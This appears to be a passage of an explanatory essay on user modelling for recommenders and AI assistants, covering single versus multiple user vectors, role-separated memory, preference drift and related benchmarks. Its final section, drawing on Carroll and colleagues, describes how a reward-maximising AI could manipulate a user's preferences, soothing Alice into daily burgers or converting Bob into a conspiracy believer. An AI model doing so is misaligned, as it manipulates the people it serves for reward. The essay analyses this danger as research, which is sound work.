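One common training method, alternating least squares, holds the item vectors fixed and finds the user vectors that best fit the known ratings. It then holds the user vectors fixed, improves the item vectors the same way, and repeats both steps until the predictions stop improving. The system can then score items that a user has never rated and recommend the highest-scoring ones.

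The system gives two items similar vectors if the same people like them, and very different vectors if people who like one tend to dislike the other. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the vectors mean. This lets the system learn from other users that someone who likes one thriller will probably like another. But it can also lead the system to treat a user's liking for one item as evidence that they will dislike another, regardless of that user's own ratings.

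### Four dishes and one user vector

This can prevent a system from recommending two things that a user likes. For example, suppose the system has four dishes, each represented by a vector of length 1 that points in a different direction. The first number in each vector roughly represents heat, and the second represents effort.

| Dish | Direction | Vector | Score for a user at (x, y) | Score for a user with both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) |
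| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiery noodles | 0° | (1, 0) | x | 1 |
| Dinner-party roast | 90° | (0, 1) | y | 0 |
| Mild stew | 180° | (−1, 0) | −x | 1 |
| Beans on toast | 270° | (0, −1) | −y | 0 |

The woman wants the noodles for herself and the stew for her son, so a good list of two would contain both. For that to happen, x and −x would both have to be higher than y and −y. But one of x and −x is always zero or less, and one of y and −y is always zero or more, so at least one dish she wants scores no higher than one she doesn't. The best possible result is a four-way tie, which happens only at (0, 0).

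That point is also the average of her two tastes, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Averaging them leaves the system with no information about her, even though both tastes are strong. A list of three could include both the noodles and the stew, but the roast or the beans would then rank first unless there was a tie.

In the last column, she has two vectors, and each dish's final score is the higher of its scores with those vectors. The noodles score 1 with the first vector and −1 with the second, so their final score is 1. The stew also gets a final score of 1, from the second vector. The other two dishes score 0 with both vectors, so the noodles and the stew take the top two places.

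### When can a system recommend items together?

In *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem for any number of items. They call a set of K items jointly accessible if some user vector would make those items the system's top K recommendations.

Their first theorem gives an exact test for whether a set of K items is jointly accessible. Adding up the item vectors in each possible set of K items gives one point per set. A set is jointly accessible if and only if its point is a corner of the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. This is because a user's total score for a set is the inner product of the user vector with the set's point, and the highest inner product over the hull is always at a corner.

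The four neighbouring pairs of dishes add up to (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the corners of a square. The two opposite pairs, noodles with stew and roast with beans, both add up to (0, 0), the middle of the square. So a single user vector can produce any of the neighbouring pairs but neither of the opposite ones.

When all item vectors have the same length, an equivalent test for pairs compares the items' regions. An item's region is the set of directions closer to it than to any other item. A system can recommend two items together if and only if their regions share a border. The noodles' region borders the roast's and the beans' regions, which separate it from the stew's.

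Guo and colleagues also prove that a system that can recommend every item individually may be unable to recommend some of them together, as in the dinner example. Their last theorem shows that multiple vectors can remove the problem. If a user has at least K vectors, and each item's score comes from the vector that suits it best, then any K items can be the top K, provided that each can rank first on its own.

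These theorems show what is possible, but not how often the problem occurs or whether a system will learn the right vectors. Guo and colleagues therefore trained ordinary single-vector systems on simulated and real ratings and looked at the top two recommendations for each user.

In the first simulation, every user had two interests, chosen at random. Among the 400 most popular items, the trained system recommended 36% of all possible pairs to at least one user. An ideal system given both of each user's interests would have recommended 54%. The trained system also recommended the most similar pairs more than ten times as often as the least similar pairs, while the ideal system recommended both about equally often.

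The second simulation had five topics, one of which was very different from the rest. A fifth of users liked that topic and one of the four more widely liked topics. More than 99% of the items that the system recommended to these users came from the unusual topic, when about 45% should have. The system never recommended an item from each of their two topics together, although an ideal system would have done so 30% of the time. The researchers designed this simulation to produce a conflict, so it shows how bad the problem can get rather than how bad it usually is.

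The test on real ratings used about nine million from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The system recommended 89% of the 400 most popular films to someone, but it recommended only 8% of the possible pairs of these films together. Similar films again appeared together almost 100 times as often as dissimilar ones. Nobody knows which pairs would have been ideal for these users, so some of the gap may reflect what people like.

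Longer vectors could help in principle. If each dish had a third number, the noodles and stew might both score highly on it, and a user vector could then favour both. But training mostly uses the numbers to capture patterns that many people share, and few people may share this combination of tastes. Guo and colleagues found that using up to 128 numbers made the predictions more accurate but didn't make the recommended pairs more varied.

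### People with rare combinations of tastes

Users whose tastes rarely go together are the most affected, even if each taste is common. Many people like death metal and many like lullabies, but someone who wants both may get only one. Guo and colleagues call this stereotyping, because the system treats the user as typical of people who share one of their tastes, even if the user's own ratings show otherwise. The system can do this without demographic information, but cultural minorities may be especially affected if most other users dislike items from their culture.

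There is also evidence from real data that broad tastes lead to worse recommendations. *Can One Embedding Fit All?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the variety of each user's interests as the chance that two random items from their history belonged to different categories. Two recommender systems, tested on four datasets, generally found fewer of the items that users with more varied interests went on to choose. Those users' vectors also lay further from the items they had chosen, as expected if a single vector falls between several interests.

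The single vector may not have caused all of the difference, because someone who watches only horror films is easier to predict than someone who watches everything, however the system represents them. The best evidence that more vectors help comes from comparing one vector with several on the same people.

### PinnerSage

*PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses several vectors to represent each user of Pinterest, a site where people save images called pins. The paper illustrates the need for several vectors with a user who likes painting, shoes and science fiction. The average of the vectors for three pins on those subjects was closest to pins about energy-boosting breakfasts.

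PinnerSage builds its picture of a user in three steps:

1. It takes the pins that the user saved or clicked on in the past 90 days and puts each in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds the least variation within clusters, and stops when the remaining ones are too different.
2. It represents each cluster by its medoid, the pin with the smallest total squared distance to the others in the cluster. Because the medoid is a real pin that the user chose, it can't end up in an unrelated region as an average can.
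3. It gives each cluster a weight based on how often and how recently the user chose pins from it.

A light user might have three to five clusters, while a heavy user might have 75 to 100. To make recommendations, the system picks up to three clusters at random, with more weight giving a cluster a higher chance, and finds pins similar to their medoids.

In trials with real users, Pinterest compared PinnerSage with a system that represented each person by a single average of their past pins, weighted towards recent ones. Both groups saw the same number of recommendations. PinnerSage increased total saves and clicks by 4% on the home feed and by 20% for shopping recommendations. Saves and clicks measure engagement, so these increases don't show that people were more satisfied.

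Tests on past data suggest that the gain came from having several vectors. Pal and colleagues measured how often users' later choices closely resembled one of up to 400 recommended pins. The weighted average did 28% better than using the last pin a person chose, PinnerSage with one vector did 33% better, and PinnerSage with several vectors did 110% better.

### The costs of using many vectors

PinnerSage uses only three vectors at a time, partly because each one requires its own search through billions of pins. Using more also brought little further improvement, since people don't usually pursue many different interests in one day. Representing each cluster by a real pin, called a medoid, reduced the cost of serving recommendations by 75%, because many users share the same medoids and the system can reuse search results.

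Using more vectors also leaves less evidence for each. If a user has saved 60 pins, a single vector can be based on all 60, but each of 12 equal clusters has only five. A few pins saved for a friend's birthday might then be treated as a separate interest, although they would barely have affected an average of all the pins.

Scoring each item by its best-matching vector also ignores how badly the item fits the user's other vectors. This is fine for a feed, where a user can scroll past shoes to reach science fiction. But a user who asks an assistant for a dinner suggestion wants one good answer. Spicy noodles that suit her taste when she eats alone will score just as highly on nights when her toddler is eating too. An assistant therefore also needs to estimate which role she is in.

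### Weighting roles by their probability

One way to do this is to work out how good each response would be in each role, then average those values according to how likely each role is:

Value of a response = sum over roles of P(role | context) × value of the response in that role

The context includes the request, the conversation so far and any other clue to the role, such as the time of day. Suppose the woman asks for a dinner idea on a weekday evening. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that she is cooking for her son and a 40% chance that she is eating alone.

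| Dish | Value if cooking for her son | Value if eating alone | Expected value at 60% son | Expected value at 95% son |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiery noodles | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Mild stew | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Medium curry | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Mild noodles, chilli oil on the side | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If there is a 60% chance that her son is eating, the best choice is the mild noodles with chilli oil on the side, because she can adapt them to either situation. They remain the best choice as long as that chance is between 20% and about 83%. The stew is best above that range, and the fiery noodles are best below it. The medium curry is never the best choice. Asking who is eating would raise the expected value from 8 to 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4. By the calculation for clarifying questions, the assistant should ask as long as the question would bother her by less than the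 gain of 1.4.

The formula averages the values of the dishes, whereas the system that arrived at a heat of 5 averaged the tastes. The two methods usually give different answers, but they agree if the values are inner products, because a weighted sum of inner products equals one inner product with the weighted average of the vectors. In the four-dish example, a 60% chance of (−1, 0) and a 40% chance of (1, 0) gives the same scores as the single vector (−0.2, 0).

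So adding roles to an inner-product model produces only a single vector that moves as the probabilities change. This can still be useful, because it ranks the stew first when her son is probably eating and the noodles first when she is probably alone. But it can't represent that a half-hot dish is worth much less than half as much to a toddler. For that, the assistant needs nonlinear values, like those in the table.

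The same probabilities help the assistant learn from her choices. Suppose she picks the stew, and the assistant thinks there was an 80% chance of this if her son was eating but only 10% if she was alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is cooking for her son rises from 60% to about 92%. The assistant should therefore give the choice about 92% of its weight as evidence of what she cooks for him and 8% as evidence of what she likes when alone.

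### How well do language models keep contexts apart?

For *CUPID*, the test in which a researcher wants a paper to stress different methods for different colleagues, Kim and colleagues wrote 756 conversation histories, split equally among three kinds. In "consistent" histories, at least one earlier conversation involved the same context and wish as the new request. "Contrastive" histories also included a conflicting wish from another context. "Changing" histories included an older wish that the user had since reversed.

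The simulated users rarely stated their wishes outright. They named the context in their first message, then complained about the assistant's answers until one satisfied them. The table gives scores out of 100 for how well four of the ten models, all now outdated, inferred the wish behind the new request.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | All histories | Only the relevant conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
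| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 76.3 |

A conflicting wish lowered the three stronger models' scores by only three to five points. Removing all the irrelevant conversations raised their scores by more than 20 points, so these conversations hurt performance even when they didn't contradict the wish that applied.

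Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 used a preference from the wrong context in 86% of its worst answers. Llama 3.1 405B made that mistake in 40% of its worst answers, and in 50% it guessed from the new request alone instead of using the history.

Models also did better when the relevant conversations were the most recent ones. Favouring recent evidence makes sense when a person's wishes have changed, but it can mislead a model when the person has only switched roles. For example, a manager may want help with work on Monday morning when her most recent conversations are all about her children's weekend.

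The test was easier than real life in some ways. Each wish depended on a single factor, such as which colleague was involved, and the user always named it. Real users may not mention who else is involved, and several factors may matter at once.

Results with real people suggest that roles are much harder to use in practice. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to represent each person as a set of codes from a shared list. Each code is supposed to capture a lasting trait, such as valuing efficiency, though the codes have no names. The model combines a person's codes with the current request to predict what that person will want.

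EpiPersona was tested on choices between two chatbot responses from Prism, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, predicted 59.4% of choices correctly when given EpiPersona's descriptions of the participants, and 56.3% with no information about them. Guessing would get 50%. On a second dataset, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

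EpiPersona did have an advantage on requests unlike anything in a person's history. Its accuracy was 0.043 lower on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones, compared with drops of 0.144 and 0.178 for two methods that describe each person in words. This is some evidence that separating the person from the situation helps in new situations. But a gain of three percentage points over knowing nothing about someone is small, so an assistant shouldn't rely heavily on such predictions.

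### Memory separated by role

An assistant that keeps written notes can separate them by role too. One possible design has a shared section and a section for each role. The shared section might record that the woman is allergic to penicillin and likes short answers. The parent section might record that her son won't eat spicy food, and the manager section that she writes formally to clients. When she makes a request, the assistant infers which role she is in, then reads the shared section and the section for that role.

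This keeps the condition attached to each preference, so a note about her son's food doesn't affect what the assistant suggests when she eats alone. It also makes a note about a medical appointment less likely to influence an email to a client.

Keeping roles strictly separate works badly when they overlap. Suppose a manager is organising a family day at her office, and her son will be there. If the assistant has recorded his nut allergy only in her parent section, and reads only her work section, it could order a cake that makes him ill. An assistant should therefore be able to read several sections at once, and should check the safety notes in every section.

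Separation also forces the assistant to learn the same thing several times. If she dislikes long answers in all five of her roles, an assistant with five unconnected sections has to be corrected in each one. A standard statistical remedy is to start each role from her general preference and move away from it as evidence builds up:

Estimate for a role = (n × average in that role + k × general average) / (n + k)

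Here n is the number of observations in the role, and k sets how much evidence the assistant needs before it treats the role as different. Suppose her general average for heat is 7, and she has cooked for guests once, at a heat of 3. With k = 3, the estimate for guests is (3 + 21) / 4 = 6. If she has cooked for guests nine times, always at a heat of 3, the estimate falls to (27 + 21) / 12 = 4. A higher k makes the assistant less likely to read too much into one dinner, but slower to recognise a real difference.

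The formula suits tastes but not facts such as an allergy, for which a single clear statement should be enough. Also, if the general figure averages opposite tastes, it may match neither. When she takes on a new role, such as cooking for her sick father, a general heat of 7 may be a bad starting point, and the assistant would do better to ask.

Guessing the wrong role can do more damage when the assistant keeps separate notes for each role than when it keeps a single set. The assistant may leave out every relevant note and use a whole section of irrelevant ones. If it then files what it learns under the wrong role, it will also make mistakes in later conversations. It can limit the damage by weighing the roles by their probability instead of choosing the most likely one, and by leaving a note unassigned when the role is unclear.

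The user can correct these mistakes if she can see where the assistant has filed each note. She might move "prefers mild food" from the shared section to the one about her son, which takes a few seconds, while the assistant might need weeks to work out the same thing from her dinners. She may not want to divide her life into sections, though, and the assistant should be useful without that. A short label such as "when cooking for her son" is often enough, and it doesn't require the assistant to decide how many roles she has.

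## How should a user model follow changing desires?

A note that a user wants "mild food when cooking for her son" will eventually go out of date, even if the assistant filed it under the right role, because children grow up and many come to like chilli. The assistant sees only that she has picked a spicier recipe than usual, which could mean several things.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a user whose assistant has recorded that he prefers detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, he asks for short summaries with no code. He may have moved into management, or he may want brevity for team meetings and depth for design reviews. The request may also be sarcasm after a long answer. Or the recorded preference may have been wrong from the start, if he wanted detail in the first week only because he was tracking down a difficult bug.

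### Four explanations for one message

| Explanation | What the log should show | What the assistant should do with its note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing mood | He soon wants detail again, in the same setting | Leave it alone |
| Switch of role | He repeatedly wants short answers in one setting and detail in another | Add the condition |
| Lasting change | He wants short answers everywhere from some date on, often after an event that would explain it | Give the old note an end date and start a new one |
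| Earlier wrong inference | He wants short answers everywhere, and his old requests for detail turn out to have another explanation | Withdraw the note and recheck anything inferred from it |

Suppose that after the first message the assistant assigns a 50% probability to a mood, 25% to a switch of role, 15% to a lasting change and 10% to a wrong inference. These numbers are invented, but favouring the temporary explanations is reasonable. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that context shaped people's psychological expression two to three times as much as stable differences between them did.

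He then asks for short answers at work on each of the next three days. If each request has probability 0.3 under a mood and 0.9 under each of the other explanations, the probability of a mood falls to about 4%. The probabilities of the others rise to 48% for a switch of role, 29% for a lasting change and 19% for a wrong inference, in the same proportions as before. More requests from the office won't help distinguish these three, but a request from another setting might. Suppose he asks for a detailed explanation for a hobby project on Saturday. If this request has probability 0.9 under a switch of role, 0.7 under a mood, and 0.1 under either a lasting change or a wrong inference, the probability of a switch of role rises to about 86%.

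When a user starts asking for short answers, the assistant can't tell from his later behaviour whether his preference has changed lastingly or its earlier inference was wrong, because he would keep asking for short answers in either case. The assistant has to look again at the old evidence or ask him.

Katsuno and Mendelzon drew a similar distinction for databases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). An "update" brings the database into line with a world that has changed, while a "revision" adds new information about a world that has stayed the same. If the user liked detail until March, the assistant's old conclusions may have been right at the time. If he never did, they were probably wrong even then, including any guess that he would like long travel itineraries. The assistant's own suggestions may also cause a lasting change, and whether the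 assistant should follow that change is a separate question.

### How confidence should fade

People often change without mentioning it, so an assistant should become less sure of a preference as time passes without new evidence. Suppose a preference has a 10% chance of changing each month. The probability that it has lasted n months is 0.9ⁿ, so an assistant that was certain of the preference at the start should be 81% confident after two months and about 53% confident after six. If it started at 80% confidence, it should be about 43% confident after six months.

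This calculation ignores people who return to an old preference. If 5% of those who have dropped it take it up again each month, confidence that the user has the preference falls to about 58% after six months and eventually levels off at one third. *PersonaTree* (2026) uses a formula that likewise moves confidence back towards a baseline instead of towards zero. After a long silence, the assistant should be about as uncertain about the user's preference as it would be about a stranger's, rather than assume that he now dislikes what he used to like.

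The hard part is choosing how quickly a user model should forget. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) contrasts having a bagel for breakfast, which is out of date the next day, with working as a teacher, which may be true for years. Its 909 simulated histories also contain routines that recur, facts that users revise, and one-off facts that hold for a few weeks. With a single rate of decay, a system either forgets lasting facts too early or keeps temporary ones too long.

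The content of a statement also isn't enough to predict how long it will stay true. In the same simulated histories, content alone could explain at most 36% of the variation in how long facts lasted, because the same kind of fact was lasting for one user and temporary for another. Someone who has been vegetarian for twenty years will probably be vegetarian next month, but someone who started as a New Year's resolution may not be. So the assistant also has to learn from each person's history.

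Designers often set decay rates by category. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) uses a half-life of six days for preferences and habits and twelve days for health information. After six months, a health note would have less than 0.01% of its original weight. That weight might be acceptable for deciding which notes to look at first, but it would be a very poor estimate of the probability that someone is still allergic to penicillin.

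Hossain and colleagues use three decay rates, equivalent to half-lives of about 69 days for stable preferences, seven days for contextual ones and a day and a half for temporary goals. When they had the system learn the rates instead, the three drifted towards a single value and the system followed fewer genuine changes.

Whatever the decay rate, it is better to lower the confidence in a note when reading it than to alter the stored record. *Springdrift* (2026) does this with a 30-day half-life. If the designers later find that a preference lasts longer than they assumed, they can recalculate the confidence from the original entry.

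### What a life event should change

Some events should lower the assistant's confidence immediately. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The user hasn't said anything new about commuting, but the assistant should no longer suggest a cycle route. The user may still love cycling, so the assistant should keep its note about cycling but not act on it until the leg heals.

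A promotion is harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant is 81% sure that a man wants detailed explanations, and he mentions that he now runs his department. If the assistant estimates a 40% chance that the promotion would change this preference, its confidence should fall to 0.81 × 0.6, or about 49%. It shouldn't assign the other 51% to "wants short summaries", since he may want something else, such as a recommendation with reasons. Until it has more evidence, it should treat the preference as unknown.

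The assistant should also lower its confidence in related preferences, such as how he likes his reports written, but it has no reason to doubt that he likes chilli. *PACMI* (2026) recommends that an assistant recheck its restaurant suggestions and its assumptions about the commute when a user moves house.

The 40% is a guess, and there is little direct evidence on how often events change everyday preferences. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected some by following 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 preferences on subjects such as food, daily routines and risk. They also named something new they expected to do before the next survey, and rated six preferences that it could change. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

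Li and colleagues analysed 470 planned events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. That share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four.

The chance that any single preference changes is lower than 17.5%. After the events that qualified, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved, so each rating had about an 8% chance of moving (0.175 × 2.6 / 6). The true chance is slightly higher, because this estimate leaves out events after which only one rating or all six moved. An assistant that was 90% sure of a preference should therefore be about 83% sure after an event like these. Ordinary fading at 10% a month would lower its confidence by the same amount in about three weeks.

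A new baby or a bereavement would probably change more than the experiences in this study, which people had planned. Nearly all the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The 17.5% also includes any movement that would have happened without the event, since people don't always give the same rating twice. Researchers could estimate this ordinary variation using the events in the dataset that people cancelled or postponed.

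### Four ways to update

Recency weighting gives newer evidence more influence. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) combines the average of a recent window with a running estimate of this form:

New estimate = β × old estimate + (1 − β) × latest observation

Suppose β is 0.8 and a woman who likes a heat of 9 cooks five dinners in a row for her son at a heat of 1. The estimate falls from 9 to 3.6, although her own taste hasn't changed. This method can follow gradual change without explaining it, but it also treats a temporary role, such as cooking for someone else, as a change of taste.

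Discounting old evidence can also lose useful information. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Koren tried several rates of decay on more than 100 million Netflix ratings and got the best predictions with no decay, even though people's tastes did change. Many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped the system learn which films appeal to the same people. Koren improved the predictions by modelling lasting tastes and temporary effects separately. An assistant's notes about one person don't help it learn what other people like, so the result doesn't show that assistants should never discount old notes.

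*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting the old value with the new one for facts that change, such as addresses and schedules. Systems that keep every version often retrieve the old and new values together, without dates to show which is newer, so the assistant may average them or pick the old one.

Overwriting an old preference is a poor choice if it still holds in another setting. Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE, which can narrow a preference to one setting, with a system that replaced any preference a new statement contradicted. When simulated users switched context, CAPTURE narrowed the preference 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the other system. CAPTURE also accepted 9% of misleading signals, such as sarcasm and typos, compared with 24% for the replacing system and 41% for a system that favoured recent messages. All three followed 81% to 86% of genuine changes,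 so they differed mainly in how often they treated misleading signals as changes.

CAPTURE had an advantage in this test because its training data came from the same generator as the test data. Most of its gain came from that training, since an ordinary model trained on the same labels accepted 12% of the misleading signals.

Dated entries preserve an old preference with its dates, setting, and supporting evidence. *MoM* (2026) recommends keeping superseded records as history so that they no longer compete with current ones. If the change proves temporary, the assistant can restore the old entry.

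Dates help only if the model acts on them. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), telling GPT-4.1-mini always to prefer the later of two conflicting facts raised its accuracy only from 20.5% to 22.0%. Chao and colleagues found a similar problem in 400 simulated cases where an event had implicitly invalidated an old belief. When a later message had changed the same fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when the request assumed the old belief was still true.

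Chao and colleagues had a model label old entries "keep", "stale", "replace" or "unknown" as new evidence arrived. "Unknown" suits the man who has just been promoted. Labelling raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was smallest on ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old belief nor the event, and the labelled system still succeeded on less than half of these.

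An assistant can update an old belief about a user's preference by asking again. Under the value-of-information rule, it should ask once it is unsure enough for an answer to be worth the interruption. Suppose a man wants either a detailed or a short explanation. The right one is worth 10 to him, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the interruption of a question takes away 2. If the assistant is still at least 50% sure that he wants detail, a clear answer adds 10 × (1 − confidence), so it should ask once its confidence drops below 80%. If its confidence starts at 100% and falls by 10% a month, that happens in the third month. A major life event could lower its confidence that far in a day. Even then, the assistant should wait to ask until he makes a request that the answer would affect.

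### Testing whether models notice a change

Logs of real conversations rarely record when a preference changed, so Li and colleagues built a benchmark from simulated conversations. Language models generated life events for 360 simulated users and wrote six months of conversations for each, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. Some events changed a group of related preferences. The user mentioned these events without saying which preferences had changed, although later conversations sometimes showed the new ones.

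In one example, a restaurant owner wants comfort after a breakup and responds well to stories and imagery. Her restaurant then burns down, the community rebuilds it, and she wins a heritage award. By late autumn she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model must choose the best of five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong replies is a story in the style she used to like.

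The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, 59% of them about preferences that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. Models averaged 27.9% on unchanged preferences, so most of the difficulty did not come from preferences changing.

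When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The rate was 38.2% for conversations written by o3, but 25.7% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half the questions. It may therefore depend on how the old preference appears in the text. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences was similar across conversations from all three.

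Searching the history for relevant messages lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, less often than picking the same number of messages at random would. Keyword search relies on shared words, and a message about a fire has few in common with a request for encouragement.

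Li and colleagues then tested two newer models on 200 of the questions about changed preferences to see whether the models failed to find the evidence or failed to interpret it.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the conversations about the old preference, the event and any sign of the new preference | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

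Removing irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, but the added sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. For GPT-6 Astra, a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it helped nearly as much, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox made no difference. The result for Gemini 4 is less clear because the irrelevant sentence also raised its score, by 4.6 points. Even so, the test suggests that models often fail to infer a change from evidence they already have. In practice, an assistant could get a sentence like the added one by asking the user about the event.

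GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 both did worse when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations than when they read the conversations directly. Although they were told to record any changed preferences in the notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 scored 42.0%.

Each question has one designated answer, but real people respond to the same event in different ways. A restaurant owner could survive a fire and still like stories, for example. To check whether the answers were reasonable, Li and colleagues showed three people the user's profile, the old preference and the messages about the event for 60 questions. The majority chose the designated new preference for 86.7% of the questions. This suggests that the intended change was usually the most plausible of the five options, but not that a real person would have changed in that way, or at all. The multiple-choice format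 also doesn't let the assistant ask the user, which would often be the best response.

The scores also depend on how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history, and 9.4% of the candidates passed. This removed questions that a model could answer from the current conversation alone but left those where the obvious reply was wrong, so a model can score below chance. On a set that required only three of the five models to fail, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. Models still did slightly worse on changed preferences in that set, so the pattern doesn't depend on the strict filter. However, 52.8% is not an estimate of how often an assistant would recognise a real user's current preference.

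## Which desires should count when the assistant can change them?

An assistant's suggestions and explanations can affect what a user wants next, so it may cause some of the changes in preference that it is trying to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food.

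Suppose Alice worries about her health and wants no fast food. Left to herself, she would relax a little within a year and want a burger on Fridays. But the assistant could talk her out of worrying, and then she would happily eat burgers every day. The daily burger-eater would be satisfied and would approve of how the assistant had treated her, while today's Alice would be horrified. Even a user model that described all three versions of Alice correctly wouldn't settle which one the assistant should serve.

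### The dynamic-reward model

Most alignment methods represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets that function change. It has five parts:

- the possible states of the world;
- the possible "cognitive states" of the person, each written θ, which cover anything that affects how she rates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
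- the actions open to the AI;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next world state and each next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action;
- a reward function for each θ.

In an assistance game, θ is hidden, but the assistant can't change it. Here the assistant's actions can change θ, and the same burger can rate high under one θ and low under another.

A plan is optimal for a particular θ if its steps have the highest expected total rating under that θ. Sometimes no plan is optimal for every θ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call this normatively ambiguous, because choosing a plan requires choosing which θ's ratings should count.

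Under one proposed definition, an AI influences a person if its actions make any of her future cognitive states more or less likely than if it did nothing. An objective then creates an incentive to influence her if every plan that maximises the objective influences her.

### How an assistant could make Alice easier to please

Suppose the assistant interacts with Alice over two months. In the first month, it either encourages her to eat well or soothes her worries about her health. In the second month, it orders her dinner. By then, she is health-minded if it encouraged her and unconcerned about her health if it soothed her. The ratings in the table are invented.

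| What the assistant does | Rating by health-minded Alice | Rating by unbothered Alice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encourages her (month 1) | 2 | −3 |
| Soothes her (month 1) | −1 | 4 |
| Orders a healthy dinner (month 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Orders a burger (month 2) | −8 | 10 |

A system that maximises Alice's satisfaction as she feels it at the time uses her health-minded ratings in the first month and whichever ratings she then holds in the second. Encouragement followed by a healthy dinner scores 2 + 5 = 7. Soothing followed by a burger scores −1 + 10 = 9, so the system soothes her. The burger scores well only because soothing has changed her ratings. If the system encouraged her and then ordered the burger, the total would be 2 − 8 = −6.

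A longer relationship makes soothing more attractive, because each further month adds 10 points instead of 5. Even if soothing had scored 300 points less than encouragement in the first month, its total would be higher after a little over five years. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where one action permanently switches a person from one set of preferences to another. If the person's average rating would be higher after the switch than it could be without the switch, a system that maximises these ratings and plans far enough ahead will always make the switch.

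The calculation also assumes that a 10 from unbothered Alice is worth twice as much as a 5 from health-minded Alice. Rewards have no natural units, so her behaviour can't show whether this is true. A system that adds up ratings or clicks makes the assumption anyway.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences change. The table applies them to Alice, with doing nothing scored as 0. We assume that she would stay health-minded for these two months if the assistant did nothing.

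| Objective | Whose ratings count | Encouragement, then a healthy dinner | Soothing, then a burger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is at each moment | 7 | 9 |
| Myopic reward | The same, but looking only one month ahead | 2 in month 1 | −1 in month 1 |
| Final reward | Alice as she is at the end | 7 | 14 |
| Initial reward | Alice as she is at the start | 7 | −9 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Alice as she would have been without the assistant | 7 | −9 |
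| Constrained real-time reward | Alice at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't change her | 7 | Not allowed |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Alice the designers choose | 7 or −2 | −9 or 14 |
| ParetoUD | Every Alice who could exist | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Only real-time and final reward clearly favour soothing her, but each of the others fails on her case or another one.

**The present self.** Real-time reward resembles the objective of recommender systems that plan ahead to collect as many clicks as possible, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories he rates each further one at +100. His total rating is positive from the third exposure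 onwards, so the AI gets more reward by converting him.

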